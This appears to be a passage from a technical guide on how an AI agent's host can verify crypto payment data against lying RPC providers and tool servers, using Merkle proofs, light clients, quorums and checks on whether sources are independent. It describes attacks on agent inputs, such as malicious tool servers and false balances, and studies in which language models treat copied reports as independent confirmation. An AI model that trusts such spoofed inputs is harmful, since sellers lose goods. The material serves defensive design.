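The state root is the top of a Merkle tree, which is also the structure of Maxwell's receipt log. This example uses a tree of four accounts and a toy hash function that can be worked out by hand, where h(x, y) is the last two digits of 31x + 17y. The seller owns account 3, which holds 2 ETH.

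| Part of the tree | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaf 1 (12 ETH) | h(1, 12) | 35 |
| Leaf 2 (5 ETH) | h(2, 5) | 47 |
| Leaf 3, the seller (2 ETH) | h(3, 2) | 27 |
| Leaf 4 (30 ETH) | h(4, 30) | 34 |
| Left pair | h(35, 47) | 84 |
| Right pair | h(27, 34) | 15 |
| Root | h(84, 15) | 59 |

The client knows only the root, 59. The provider sends the seller's balance and two *sibling hashes*, 34 for the neighboring leaf and 84 for the left pair. The client computes h(3, 2) = 27, h(27, 34) = 15 and h(84, 15) = 59. The final result matches the root, so the client accepts the balance.

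Now suppose the provider claims that the buyer's 40 ETH has arrived and the balance is 42. The client computes h(3, 42) = 7, h(7, 34) = 95 and h(84, 95) = 19. The final result is not 59, so the client rejects the balance.

The provider can also lie about the sibling hashes, and with the toy function this works. If it sends 94 instead of 34, then h(7, 94) = 15 and the root comes out as 59 again. Finding 94 takes at most 100 tries, because there are only 100 possible hashes. Keccak-256 has 2^256 possible hashes, or about 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash. The provider therefore cannot build a path from the false balance to the genuine root, even with stolen keys, because the calculation doesn't use any keys.

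The proofs stay short because doubling the number of accounts adds only one sibling hash. A tree of a million accounts needs 20.

### Ethereum's version

Ethereum's *EIP-1186* defines `eth_getProof`, a request for such proofs. The client sends an address, a list of storage keys and a block number. The provider returns the account's balance, its transaction count and hashes of its code and storage, along with the tree nodes that connect them to the state root.

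Each node in Ethereum's tree has up to 16 branches instead of two. The hash of the address, read one hexadecimal digit at a time, determines which branch to take at each level. Another customer's balance lies on a different path, so an attacker can't present a true answer to the wrong question, as the attacker did with invoice 5070. A node with all 16 branches takes 532 bytes, so with 300 million accounts a proof would be roughly 4 kilobytes.

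If the buyer pays in a token such as a dollar stablecoin, the seller's balance is stored in the token's contract, a program on the chain, rather than in the seller's own account. An account proof first connects the contract's storage hash to the state root, and a storage proof then connects the seller's balance to that storage hash. The host has to know the genuine contract's address and the storage key of the balance in advance, since a fake token can also have valid proofs.

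The provider can also use the tree to prove that an entry does not exist, by showing the path as far as it goes, to an empty branch or to a leaf that belongs to a different address. If the seller creates a new address for every sale and the buyer hasn't paid, the address is missing from the tree, and an honest provider can prove it. Under the previous section's advice, the host treats a tool server's unsigned "no payment found" as a missing answer, but it can believe that answer when this proof accompanies it.

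If the seller uses one address for all customers, its balance does not show who paid, so the host needs proof of the buyer's particular transaction. Each block header also contains the roots of a tree of the block's transactions and a tree of their receipts. A path in the first tree proves the recipient and the amount, and a path in the second proves that the transaction succeeded. Requiring both proofs exposes a buyer who signs a transfer of 40 ETH but never submits it, which comparing transaction hashes could not do.

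### Where the header comes from

An attacker who cannot fit a false balance under the genuine root can invent a new root. In the toy example, the provider would build a tree in which the seller has 42 ETH, put its root, 19, in a made-up header and send both. Every path would verify against that root. A host that takes the header from the provider again lets the provider vouch for itself, so *EIP-1186* promises verification only to clients that have a trusted block hash.

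A *light client* finds the right header without storing the chain. It relies on *validators*, participants who lock up ETH as a stake and sign blocks. Every 27 hours or so, Ethereum draws a *sync committee* of 512 validators at random, whose members sign each new header. Helios, an open-source light client from the venture capital firm a16z, uses these signatures as follows, according to a16z crypto's *Building Helios* and the protocol's specification, Ethereum's *Altair Light Client*:

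1. Helios starts from a *checkpoint*, the hash of a recent block that it trusts. This is the trust anchor.
2. It asks a server for that block's header and the committee's public keys. It hashes the header, compares the result with the checkpoint, and checks a Merkle path from the keys to the header.
3. It asks for a newer header with the committee's combined signature. The header comes with Merkle paths to the latest finalized block and to the next committee's keys.
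4. It verifies the signature with the keys it already has. If the checkpoint is several committees old, it repeats steps 3 and 4, each time using the keys it has just verified.
5. It takes the state root from the finalized block and checks the RPC provider's proofs against it.

None of the servers in these steps needs to be honest. They can withhold responses, but they cannot sign a false header without the committee's keys, so the first premise of the two-world argument does not hold here.

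The specification requires at least two-thirds of the committee (342 of 512 members) to sign an update before its finalized header is accepted. beaconcha.in's *Sync committee for a period* confirms that the committee has 512 members and serves for 256 epochs. An epoch lasts 6.4 minutes (32 slots of 12 seconds each), so the term is 27.3 hours.

Light clients also keep an *optimistic* header, which is newer but not yet final. The specification requires it to have only more than half of the highest number of signatures the client has recently seen. A client that has just started has seen none, so by the specification's code a single signature is enough. A newer block also drops out of the chain every hour or two, according to corpus.core's *Threat Model* for another light client, Colibri. For a payment of 40 ETH, the seller should wait for a finalized header, which takes at least two epochs,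 or about 13 minutes.

Under the specification, the client also compares each update with its own clock, but only to reject signatures dated in the future. A provider that withholds new updates can leave the client on an old header, which may show an address still holding ETH that its owner has since spent. The host therefore needs to set a maximum header age. In a Helios log from November 2024, reproduced in *How Does it Work?*, the latest header was 21 seconds old and the finalized one was 18 and a half minutes old. A limit of 30 minutes would leave room for normal delays. Checking the age also requires an accurate clock, so the host should not set its clock from the tool server.

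An optional rule in the specification lets a client that has seen no new finalized header for about 27 hours adopt the best update it has, even one with a single signature. The rule keeps clients running when Ethereum stops finalizing. But an attacker who isolates a client for that long, and can use one committee member's key, could get the client to accept an invented header. A host that guards payments should leave the rule off and wait for a new finalized header.

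An upcoming Ethereum upgrade will change how a client links the signed header to the state root. Validators sign an outer block, which contains the execution block with the transactions and the state root. Light-client updates currently include the execution block's header. Kissling's *Add ExecutionPayloadHeader to LC data* introduced it partly to make `eth_getProof` replies easier to check. Under Ethereum's *Gloas Light Client*, updates will contain only the header's hash, so the client will have to fetch the header separately and check it against that hash. The upgrade was running on the Sepolia test network by late November 2026 and had no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

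### The checkpoint and the software

An attacker who chooses the checkpoint also chooses the first committee, and can lead the client onto a fake chain, so the host must not take the checkpoint from the RPC provider it wants to check. Helios has a built-in checkpoint and then saves the latest finalized block it has verified. It can also fetch a checkpoint from a community list of servers, but its documentation warns that these servers may return malicious ones.

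Old checkpoints are risky because validators can withdraw their stake and still have their keys. An attacker who collects enough old keys could sign an alternative history from a time when those validators were active, and a client that has been offline since then could not tell it from the real one. a16z crypto estimates a safe checkpoint age of two weeks in the worst case and many months in practice, while corpus.core estimates two to four months. Ecosyste.ms' *Helios*, a copy of the project's documentation from May 2025, states that Helios by default warns about a checkpoint more than two weeks old but continues. The option `--strict-checkpoint-age` makes it stop. The seller should turn that on, since a fresh checkpoint is only 32 bytes long and takes almost no effort to get.

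The host also has to trust the light client's own code, which the May 2025 documentation describes as unaudited. An older copy from a16z also discouraged high-value transactions, but the May 2025 version omits that warning. The recommended installation command downloads a script and runs it immediately, which is how Codecov's customers ran an altered script. An operator can avoid this by building a reviewed version from source and recording its hash.

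### What a false committee signature costs

Validators who vote for two conflicting blocks can lose part of their stake, a penalty called *slashing*. Sync committee members are not slashed for signing a false header. Developers disagree about how much this matters.

*EIP-8390* (Lion, 2026) proposes abolishing the committee. The committee makes up 0.06% of about 900,000 validators, and its members could sign a header for a chain that does not exist and "lose nothing". Attackers would have to sacrifice about 14 million ETH, a third of all staked ETH, to reverse a finalized block. Snowfork, which develops a bridge between Ethereum and Polkadot, made a similar objection earlier in *The Problem*. Members who signed one false header and then fell silent would lose at most 0.1 ETH each for missing their duties, or about 51 ETH for the whole committee.

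corpus.core considers an attack economically infeasible. To get 342 seats by chance, an attacker would need about 70% of all validators, which would cost $67 billion at $3,000 per ETH. This relies on the average number of seats, and luck varies. With 60% of validators, an attacker would reach 342 in roughly one term out of 1,000, or once in three years. With a third of them, it would practically never happen. But the calculation prices an attacker who buys validators, and bribing or hacking the members of one committee could be far cheaper.

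Succinct's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Sync Committee* argues that reputation and the law deter validators from signing false headers, because signatures identify the validators who made them and many belong to well-known companies. Lido and Coinbase, two large staking services, controlled more than 40% of the stake when Succinct wrote. That would give them about 205 sync committee seats on average, and 171 refusals are enough to block a false header. This is a good argument that these companies won't deliberately commit fraud, but a weaker one that intruders won't, since intruders who broke into both companies would control the same 205 seats.

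*EIP-7657* (Kissling, 2024) proposes slashing members who sign conflicting headers, but the proposal is stagnant. Kissling points out that a penalty can only follow an attack, and advises applications protecting more than 16,384 ETH (512 stakes of 32 ETH) to add another safeguard. The 342 members needed for an attack would have only 10,944 ETH at stake between them.

For the seller, a lying RPC provider is a much more likely danger than a corrupt committee, because 342 validators would be very unlikely to risk prosecution over 40 ETH. However, the same false header could deceive many clients at once, so the validators' potential gain is the total value those clients protect. A bridge holding hundreds of millions of dollars has good reason to require more than the committee's signatures.

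Lion would replace the committee with zero-knowledge proofs, short certificates that someone has carried out a long computation correctly. The computation here is checking the votes of *all* validators. One graphics processor can now produce such a proof within an epoch, according to Lion, and a client can verify it in milliseconds. The draft leaves open who would publish the proofs or pay for them, and it would break every existing Helios-type client. Its discussion page, also titled *EIP-8390* (2026), listed no outside reviews as of August 20, 2026.

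### Contract calls

Many questions have no single stored answer. To find out how many dollars a decentralized exchange would pay for 40 ETH, a client normally sends an `eth_call`, and the provider runs the exchange's contract and returns the result. That result isn't stored in any tree, so the provider cannot prove it with a single path.

A light client can run the contract itself. It fetches the code and checks that its hash matches the code hash in the proven account. Whenever the contract reads a balance or a storage value, the client fetches that value with a proof. According to corpus.core's *Call Proof*, the check has to cover every account, piece of code and storage value that the call uses. If all of them are genuine, the client gets the same result an honest node would have computed for that block.

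*Building Helios* describes a theoretical attack in which a dishonest provider reports a bad price, the user agrees to accept too few tokens, and the provider profits from the difference. Local execution prevents this by exposing the false price, but the provider could still withhold the user's transaction.

### Tools, delays and data

Helios runs beside the host and answers ordinary RPC requests at a local address, so existing software can use it with little change. a16z crypto claimed it starts in about two seconds, but the log from November 2024 shows it taking seven. The provider must support `eth_getProof`. In May 2025, Alchemy supported it but Infura did not. a16z's *Releases* lists updates for Fusaka, Ethereum's December 2025 upgrade, and version 0.11.0 later that month.

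Colibri fetches and checks blocks when someone asks, rather than following the chain continuously. In tests by corpus.core on a fast laptop, creating and verifying a proof took 16 milliseconds for a transaction and 45 for a receipt. The seller's two lookups would therefore take about 61 milliseconds, including 15 for verification. In JavaScript, the lookups take 111 milliseconds. These figures exclude network delays, which will often be longer, but both the lookups and the delays are much shorter than the 13 minutes or more that the seller waits for finality. Kux (2026), in *Executing the Trustless Manifesto*, reported that Kohaku, Ethereum's toolkit for wallet developers, integrates Colibri. Nethereum offers a light client for .NET programs that can also detect stale headers.

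The proofs need little data. Proving one storage entry takes about 1 to 2 kibibytes, according to Immunefi's *eth_getProof accepts an unbounded Vec JsonStorageKey*, and many providers allow 100 entries per request. A new committee's 512 public keys take 24 kibibytes, so catching up from a two-week-old checkpoint takes around 300 kibibytes. SPIRENS's *Helios (trustless light client)* estimates that running a full node instead requires a 4-terabyte disk and a week of synchronization.

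### Reads that a state proof does not settle

*Event logs* are records that contracts write while they run, for example when a token changes hands. A receipt proof shows that a returned log is genuine, but not that the provider returned every log. Each header contains a compact summary of the block's logs, which can wrongly suggest that an event is present but never wrongly rules one out. A client can therefore check for missing logs by scanning the headers, downloading all the receipts of each block that might match, and recomputing their root. This is slow over a long period. Checking the current state is often easier, because the balance reflects a withdrawal even if the provider omits it from the logs.

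Pending transactions are not in any block, so no root covers them. Helios lists the request for them among those that cannot carry a proof. A provider can invent a pending payment or hide one, so the seller should not release goods because a provider reports a pending payment.

*Gas estimates* predict the fee for a transaction. A client can run the transaction against proven state to measure how much computation it needs now, but that state may change before the transaction enters a block. The client and the provider can also only guess what tip will persuade validators to include the transaction promptly.

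Off-chain prices, such as the dollar price of ETH on a conventional exchange, reach the chain when someone writes them into a contract. A storage proof shows that the contract holds a certain number, but not whether that number matches the market.

### Second-layer chains

Many payments now take place on second-layer chains such as Optimism, Base and Linea. These chains process transactions themselves and periodically post a summary, including a state root, to Ethereum. Once Ethereum has finalized the summary, a client can prove a payment in two stages, first from Ethereum's state root to the posted root, then from the posted root to the seller's balance. The kind of proof needed depends on the chain. For example, Linea's *eth_getProof* refers developers to a separate method, `linea_getProof`, to check balances against the chain's own state root.

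On Optimism and Base, a posted root starts as a claim that others can dispute for several days, so it may not be settled yet.

There is usually no posted root yet for a payment made a minute ago. Ethereum's sync committee has not signed anything about it, and the client has at best a signature from the *sequencer*, the operator that orders the chain's transactions. a16z crypto's *Helios* supports Optimism and Base, but no light client can make a recent block on those chains as secure as a finalized block on Ethereum. The sequencer's signature works like the bank's signature on its statement. It protects against false data from an RPC provider but fails if an intruder controls the signer. In the LayerZero attack of April 2026, the poisoned nodes served a second-layer chain. A seller who accepts payment on such a chain can wait for a settled root, or ask other providers about the recent block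 and compare their answers.

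## Corroborating reads and what makes them independent

A *corroborating read* asks several sources the same question and compares their answers. For example, the host might ask several RPC providers about a recent payment on a second-layer chain. This is weaker than a state proof because it shows only that the sources agree, but it works for recent blocks, exchange rates, web pages and anything else that more than one source can report. To deceive the host, an attacker has to make several sources give the same false answer. How hard that is depends on how many matching answers the host requires and whether a single fault or compromise can affect several sources.

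### Asking several sources one question

Suppose the seller has created a new address for this sale, and the host can query three providers, of which at most one is dishonest. The host does the following:

1. It fixes the question. The address's balance can change with every block, so the host has to name a block. It asks each provider for the number of its latest block and takes the middle of the three numbers, which one liar cannot push outside the range of the two honest ones. It then asks all three for the hash of that block and continues only if two agree. The hash identifies the block exactly, whereas two competing blocks can briefly have the same number.
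2. It asks each provider for the balance in that block, over a separate connection. If it had one tool server query all three, an attacker in that server could invent three matching answers.
3. It puts the answers in one format. A provider may return `0x22b1c8c1227a00000` and a tool server "40.0 ETH". The host converts hexadecimal to a whole number of wei and rejects the rounded figure, which could stand for 39.96 ETH.
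4. It counts. If at least *q* answers match, here two, the host accepts that balance. Otherwise it holds the goods.

Chen and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure the damage in their tests of ProbeID. They repeated an agent's tool calls, with identical arguments, on a trusted copy of the server. A malicious server that had changed after approval gave a false value in 93 of 1,476 calls. With ProbeID's identity check in place, 20 of 1,159 calls still returned a false value, and only the comparison revealed them. An unaltered server's responses all matched the copy's. The researchers knew that their copy was correct, but the seller has three providers and doesn't know which to trust.

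### How many sources and how many matches

Let *f* be the largest number of lying sources the host wants to withstand. The liars can coordinate and all report the same false balance, so *f* matching answers prove nothing. Among *f* + 1 matching answers, at least one comes from an honest source. Safety therefore requires

q ≥ f + 1.

The host must also be able to reach that number without the liars' help. If all *n* − *f* honest sources reply and agree, it needs n − f ≥ f + 1, or

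n ≥ 2f + 1.

Three sources and two matches withstand one liar, as long as the host can wait for every honest source. But a liar may never reply, and the host cannot distinguish a silent liar from a slow honest provider. If it has to decide after *n* − *f* replies, *f* of those may be false, which leaves n − 2f true ones. This number must be at least f + 1, so

n ≥ 3f + 1.

With three sources, the host would decide after two replies, which wouldn't match if one were false. With four, it would decide after three, of which at least two would be true. Lecture notes for University of Utah's *CS6963 Distributed Systems* reach the same total, 3*f* + 1, by adding *f* false answers, *f* + 1 true answers to outnumber them, and *f* honest sources that reply more slowly than the liars.

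| Liars to withstand (f) | Matches required (q) | Sources if the host waits for every honest reply | Sources if it decides after n − f replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) derives the larger bound for a group of servers that store a changing value. An honest server may not have received the latest change when a client asks for it. An RPC provider that is a few blocks behind causes the same problem. In general, if up to *g* honest sources are late or out of date, the host needs n ≥ 2f + g + 1.

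Slides from the University of Washington call 2*f* + 1 servers with *f* + 1 matching replies a "strawman design". That design is good enough for a seller who can wait an hour for the third provider to catch up, but a fourth source is worth adding for an agent that must act within seconds.

These formulas don't determine *f*, so the host has to assume a value. If it assumes that two sources are compromised, but three are and they return the same false answer, a rule requiring three matches will accept that answer.

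### Keeping the threshold fixed

Developers often prefer a program that returns some answer to one that returns none, so they may let it accept the majority of the sources that reply. Suppose the buyer has paid nothing and an attacker controls two of five providers. The attacker can flood the honest ones with traffic until they stop responding:

| Honest providers that reply | Replies of "0 ETH" | Replies of "40 ETH" | Majority of replies | Fixed rule of three matches |
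| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 ETH | 0 ETH |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie | No answer |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 40 ETH | No answer |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 40 ETH | No answer |

Silencing two honest providers is enough to make the majority rule accept a nonexistent payment. Under the fixed rule, the same attack only delays the sale. The difference matters because, as Castro and Liskov point out, mounting a denial-of-service attack is generally easier than taking control of an honest machine.

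The threshold also falls if an operator removes a failing provider from the list and the software recalculates the majority. A fallback list, which consults a second provider only when the first returns an error, is weaker because it accepts a single answer. The next section covers the LayerZero attack of April 2026, in which a quorum failed.

### When two sources fail together

Suppose an attacker controls each of two providers with a probability of 1%, and the two break-ins are independent. The attacker then controls both with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Now add a common cause, such as a shared supplier, that makes both wrong with a probability of 0.2%. The probability that both are wrong becomes

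0.002 + 0.998 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0021,

or 0.21%. The common cause is five times rarer than a single break-in, yet it raises the joint risk 21-fold. A third provider with the same weakness hardly helps. Even if all three must agree, the risk is still just over 0.20%, compared with 0.0001% without the common cause.

Adding a third provider while still requiring only two matches raises the independent risk from 0.01% to about 0.03%, because the attacker can use any of three pairs, but it also makes the check work more often. If each provider is unavailable 1% of the time, both of two providers reply 98.0% of the time, and at least two of three reply 99.97% of the time.

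Treating the two break-ins as independent also understates the risk. An attacker who already controls one of the seller's two providers needs only the other to steal the goods, and will try harder to get it. If this raises the chance of the second break-in from 1% to 10%, the joint risk is 0.1%, ten times the independent figure, even though the providers share no equipment. So the host should not multiply two providers' failure rates just because different companies run them.

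A related limit applies to averages, for instance of several exchange rates. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors of equal size and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources, according to a formula that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier work on combining expert judgements. At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. The formula describes ordinary errors. If an attacker controls the supplier behind all ten, they are worth one source, and that source is false.

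### What RPC providers have in common

Two providers can have different names, prices and web addresses and still share dependencies. Most of these dependencies don't appear in the replies, so the seller's operator has to ask the providers about them.

| Shared element | How both answers become false | What to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream provider | Two services forward one provider's false answer | Whose nodes each service uses |
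| Cloud company | A rogue administrator there can reach both sets of machines | Where the nodes run |
| Node software | One bug produces the same wrong result on every node | Program and version |
| DNS, which translates names into network addresses | An intruder at the company that manages both names redirects both, and can obtain valid TLS certificates for them | Who manages the domain names |
| Credential | One stolen password opens both systems | Who can log in |
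| Original document | Several pages repeat one false report | Where each page got its information |

A shared upstream provider is a realistic danger. *Depermissioning Web3* (Wang and Van Cutsem, 2025) examined 383 blockchain applications whose web pages query node providers directly. Infura served 47.5% of them and Alchemy 31.1%, followed by Binance with 12.0% and Ankr with 9.4%, though an application can use several. If two tool servers chose their providers independently in the same proportions, both would use Infura about 23% of the time. The figures come from an older dataset and count applications, not requests, so they show past concentration rather than current market shares.

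A failure at Infura on November 11, 2020, involved both a shared provider and shared software. Infura's nodes were running an old version of Geth, the most widely used Ethereum node program, with a bug that Geth's developers had since fixed. When a transaction triggered the bug, the outdated nodes split from the chain that most of the network followed. Applications that depended on Infura stopped working properly, including the wallet MetaMask, which uses Infura by default. Two applications reading from Infura could have confirmed each other's data without detecting the problem, but comparing that data with a node running a current version would have revealed the difference.

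Castro and Liskov warn that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated. To reduce the correlation, they suggest having different people administer the machines, in different places and with different configurations, and running different programs on them. For the seller, this might mean using one large provider, one smaller provider that runs its own nodes with a different program, and one node of the seller's own. The seller's own node is the most expensive, but the seller knows exactly what that node depends on.

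Wang and Van Cutsem propose an economic deterrent instead. In their protocol, a node's operator deposits money and loses part of it if a client proves that an answer was false. Like a signed reply, the deposit gives the operator a reason to be honest but does not deter an intruder, because the money at risk belongs to the operator.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

A second node program would have protected Infura's customers in 2020, but an experiment in the 1980s showed that separately written programs sometimes fail together. Engineers had proposed making critical systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. The reliability calculations assumed that the teams would make different mistakes.

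*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

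Six of the programs Knight and Leveson tested never failed, and each of the others was correct in more than 99% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times (calculated from the published test statistic). This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Using programs from two universities did not prevent this, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both.

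About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the rounded numbers a computer uses. Others had to test whether three points lie on a line and forgot one of the two possible arrangements. None of them had copied the mistake. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and competent programmers went wrong in the same parts.

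The experiment tested versions of one small program, written by students, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. A vote among all 27 versions would have been right every time, because no more than eight ever failed together. They also counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results was wrong, so two programs that failed on the same case may have given different wrong answers, which a quorum would have rejected. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they complained that their work had been described inaccurately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which revisits the question for programs written by AI, cites later work suggesting that several versions can improve reliability even if they aren't independent. The same seems true of node software. A second program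 is worth having, but its benefit can't be calculated by squaring a failure rate, because that assumes the programs fail independently.

### Copies of one page

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein mentions a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. An agent that searches the web can make this mistake without noticing, because the copies appear at different addresses and may not look alike. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used a program to search 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copies in a labelled sample came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or licensed content.

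Epistemic Guard, the software from Maxwell that also issues receipts, tries to group such copies so that they count as one source. It splits each text into overlapping runs of three or four words and measures what share of the runs two texts have in common. Maxwell tested it on 50 groups of copied pages at each of five levels of rewriting:

| Change to the copies | Groups recognized as one source |
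| --- | --- |
| New dateline or footer | 100% |
| Light edits (about 15%) | 100% |
| Intermediate edits (about 30%) | 40% |
| Restructured clauses (about 45%) | 0% |
| Heavy rewriting (over 80%) | 0% |

The drop is sudden because the software has a 25% limit for the portion of three-word runs that two texts share. If an editor replaces 15% of the words at random, 0.85³ or 61% of the runs survive, and the two texts share 44% of their distinct runs. If the editor replaces 30% of the words, 34% of the runs survive and the shared portion falls to 21%, just below the limit.

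The developer ran this test on his own tool, and it shows the limit of the approach. An honest newspaper that reprints an agency report may change little, but an attacker can have a language model rewrite one false report in 20 ways. A similar detector by Metales and colleagues recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints and none of 600 rewrites by three language models.

They also tried a method that ignores the wording and counts how many of the people, places and organizations in a report are missing from an earlier one. A rewrite adds few new names, whereas a reporter who did separate research usually adds some. The method distinguished machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognized only 17% of the derived articles that occur naturally in the news. An attacker could also make a rewrite look independent by inventing a few names.

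Comparing the text of replies, however carefully, cannot always show whether they are independent. Suppose three providers each query their own node and reply "40 ETH", while three resellers of a single node also reply "40 ETH". The two sets of replies are identical, but the first is much stronger evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that uses only the reports can always distinguish copying from independent confirmation.

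Bara also had language-model agents extract information from artificial documents, combined their reports as if they were independent, and calculated a range for the true value. With one report on one document, the range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, it contained the true value only 26% of the time, because the range was far too narrow. Spreading the reports over 16 documents removed the problem. A program for removing duplicates did not help much, because it reacted to wording. Changing how the reports looked changed its estimate of the number of sources by 1.4, while quadrupling the true number of documents changed it by only 0.04.

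The host therefore needs to know where each report came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives a strict rule for agents that store information: two records are independent only if each traces back to at least one recognized source and they share no original sources. A page of unknown origin therefore cannot count as corroboration. This will exclude some legitimate pages, but for a payment of 40 ETH that is better than accepting a false confirmation.

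### Models that count copies as confirmations

A model may not discount the copies by itself. Metales and colleagues asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, so the models could rely only on the reports in the prompt. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical copies from different outlets. For phi4, the figures were 21% and 90%. A note identifying all three as reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims with this note, but accepted 36% when the three reports differed in wording and a note identified them as rewrites.

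These are older and mostly small models. Removing the copies before the model saw them worked better than explaining them to the model. In a test with real news articles and inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when it saw every report. When it saw only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by plain copying and 34% of those in rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Metales and colleagues have no remedy for outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

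Newer models follow an instruction to count each source once, but this does not always improve their answers. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol puzzles with two sources and three reports from each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. When reports from the same source erred independently, both models estimated the probabilities almost perfectly without the instruction. With it, they used one report per source in all 744 puzzles, and their estimates were typically off by about 21 percentage points because they discarded useful evidence. Counting each source once was correct when its reports were exact copies.

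A seller who counts copies of one report as separate reports may hand over the goods without being paid, which is much worse than the delayed sale that may result from counting separate reports as one. The cautious rule is therefore reasonable for payments, though it would be a poor rule for estimating tomorrow's weather from ten thermometers.

The host's own code should count the corroborating reads. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models can detect invented statistics when examining them in isolation but do not use this ability when combining several sources. Statistically impossible figures then influenced the models' estimates as much as valid ones did. Developers who evaluate search agents should also distinguish the number of sources from their independence, as the scoring instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence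 Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) do.

### When honest sources disagree

Two honest RPC providers can give different balances because one is behind. If the buyer's payment is in block 1,000 and a provider has only reached block 998, it will correctly report that the address was empty in the latest block it has. Balances can also differ during a chain reorganization, in which the network replaces recent blocks with others. For a few seconds, two nodes may hold different blocks with the same number, one with the payment and one without.

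Asking for the balance at a specific block hash removes most of this confusion. A provider that hasn't received the block returns an error instead of an older balance, so the host can wait and ask again. If two providers still give different balances for that block, at least one is faulty or dishonest, and the host should stop the sale and alert a person.

If the host queries by a fixed block hash, a node may still answer after the network has replaced that block, so two providers can correctly confirm a payment that is no longer on the chain. Before releasing the goods, the host should ask again which hash belongs to that block number and require the same number of matches as before.

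Rounding differences can also look like errors. In a project before Knight and Leveson's, programs that did the same calculation in a different order produced slightly different results, and some appeared to have failed. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers the same function for comparing decimal numbers. Amounts in wei are whole numbers and don't need such a function, but exchange rates do. Honest exchanges also quote different prices at the same moment.

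For such values, the host can sort the answers and take the median, or middle value. Suppose two honest sources report $2,998 and $3,001 for one ETH and an attacker reports $4,000. The average is $3,333, but the median is $3,001. With 2*f* + 1 answers, of which at most *f* are dishonest, the median always lies between the lowest and the highest honest answer. If the honest answers are far apart, the attacker can still choose where in that range the median falls. The host should therefore set a maximum spread in advance, for example 1% between the closest *f* + 1 answers, and hold the transaction if they exceed it.

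Knight and Leveson describe two systems that handled disagreement this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their results differed by more than a set threshold for long enough, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

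## The LayerZero attack of April 2026

On April 18, 2026, attackers stole about $292 million in tokens from a cross-chain bridge by obtaining a valid signature on a false message. They deceived an automated bridge verifier, which was a program with fixed rules rather than a language-model agent. The verifier was like an uncompromised tool server that signs whatever a dishonest RPC provider sends it. It kept signing even after losing its outside sources.

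### The bridge and its verifier

A contract on one blockchain cannot read another blockchain, so moving tokens between two chains takes a *bridge*. Kelp DAO (also written KelpDAO, and here Kelp for short) issues rsETH, a token backed by staked ETH. Its bridge kept a reserve of rsETH in a contract on Ethereum and issued matching tokens on other chains. Suppose a customer wants to bring 10 rsETH back to Ethereum from Unichain, a second-layer chain:

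1. Kelp's contract on Unichain, the *source chain*, destroys the customer's 10 rsETH and records a message to Ethereum.
2. RPC nodes that follow Unichain report the message to a verifier. Kelp used the one run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the LayerZero messaging protocol.
3. The verifier's signing servers check that the message exists and that enough later blocks have followed it. Then they sign its hash.
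4. LayerZero's contracts on Ethereum check the signatures against a list of registered signers.
5. Kelp's contract on Ethereum releases 10 rsETH from the reserve.

No contract on Ethereum can look up whether the first step took place, so the release depends on what the RPC nodes report in the second step.

Each application chooses which verifiers must sign its messages. According to the on-chain settings reproduced in Rekt's *KelpDao*, Kelp required only the LayerZero Labs verifier for messages from Unichain and had no optional verifiers. LayerZero calls this a 1-of-1 configuration. The blockchain security company Hypernative (2026) reported that two of the three signers within that verifier had to sign. This rule protects against the theft of one signing key, but not against false data that reaches several signers.

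### March 6 to April 18

Most of the following sequence comes from LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), to which the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike contributed.

- **March 6.** Attackers tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into copying a malicious code repository. This gave them remote access to the developer's computer, where they collected session keys, the credentials that keep a user logged in.
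- **March 30 to April 16.** They used the session keys to enter LayerZero's cloud systems and explore them.
- **April 16 to 18.** They reached two of LayerZero's own RPC nodes, which ran on separate clusters in two regions, and altered the node program in memory.
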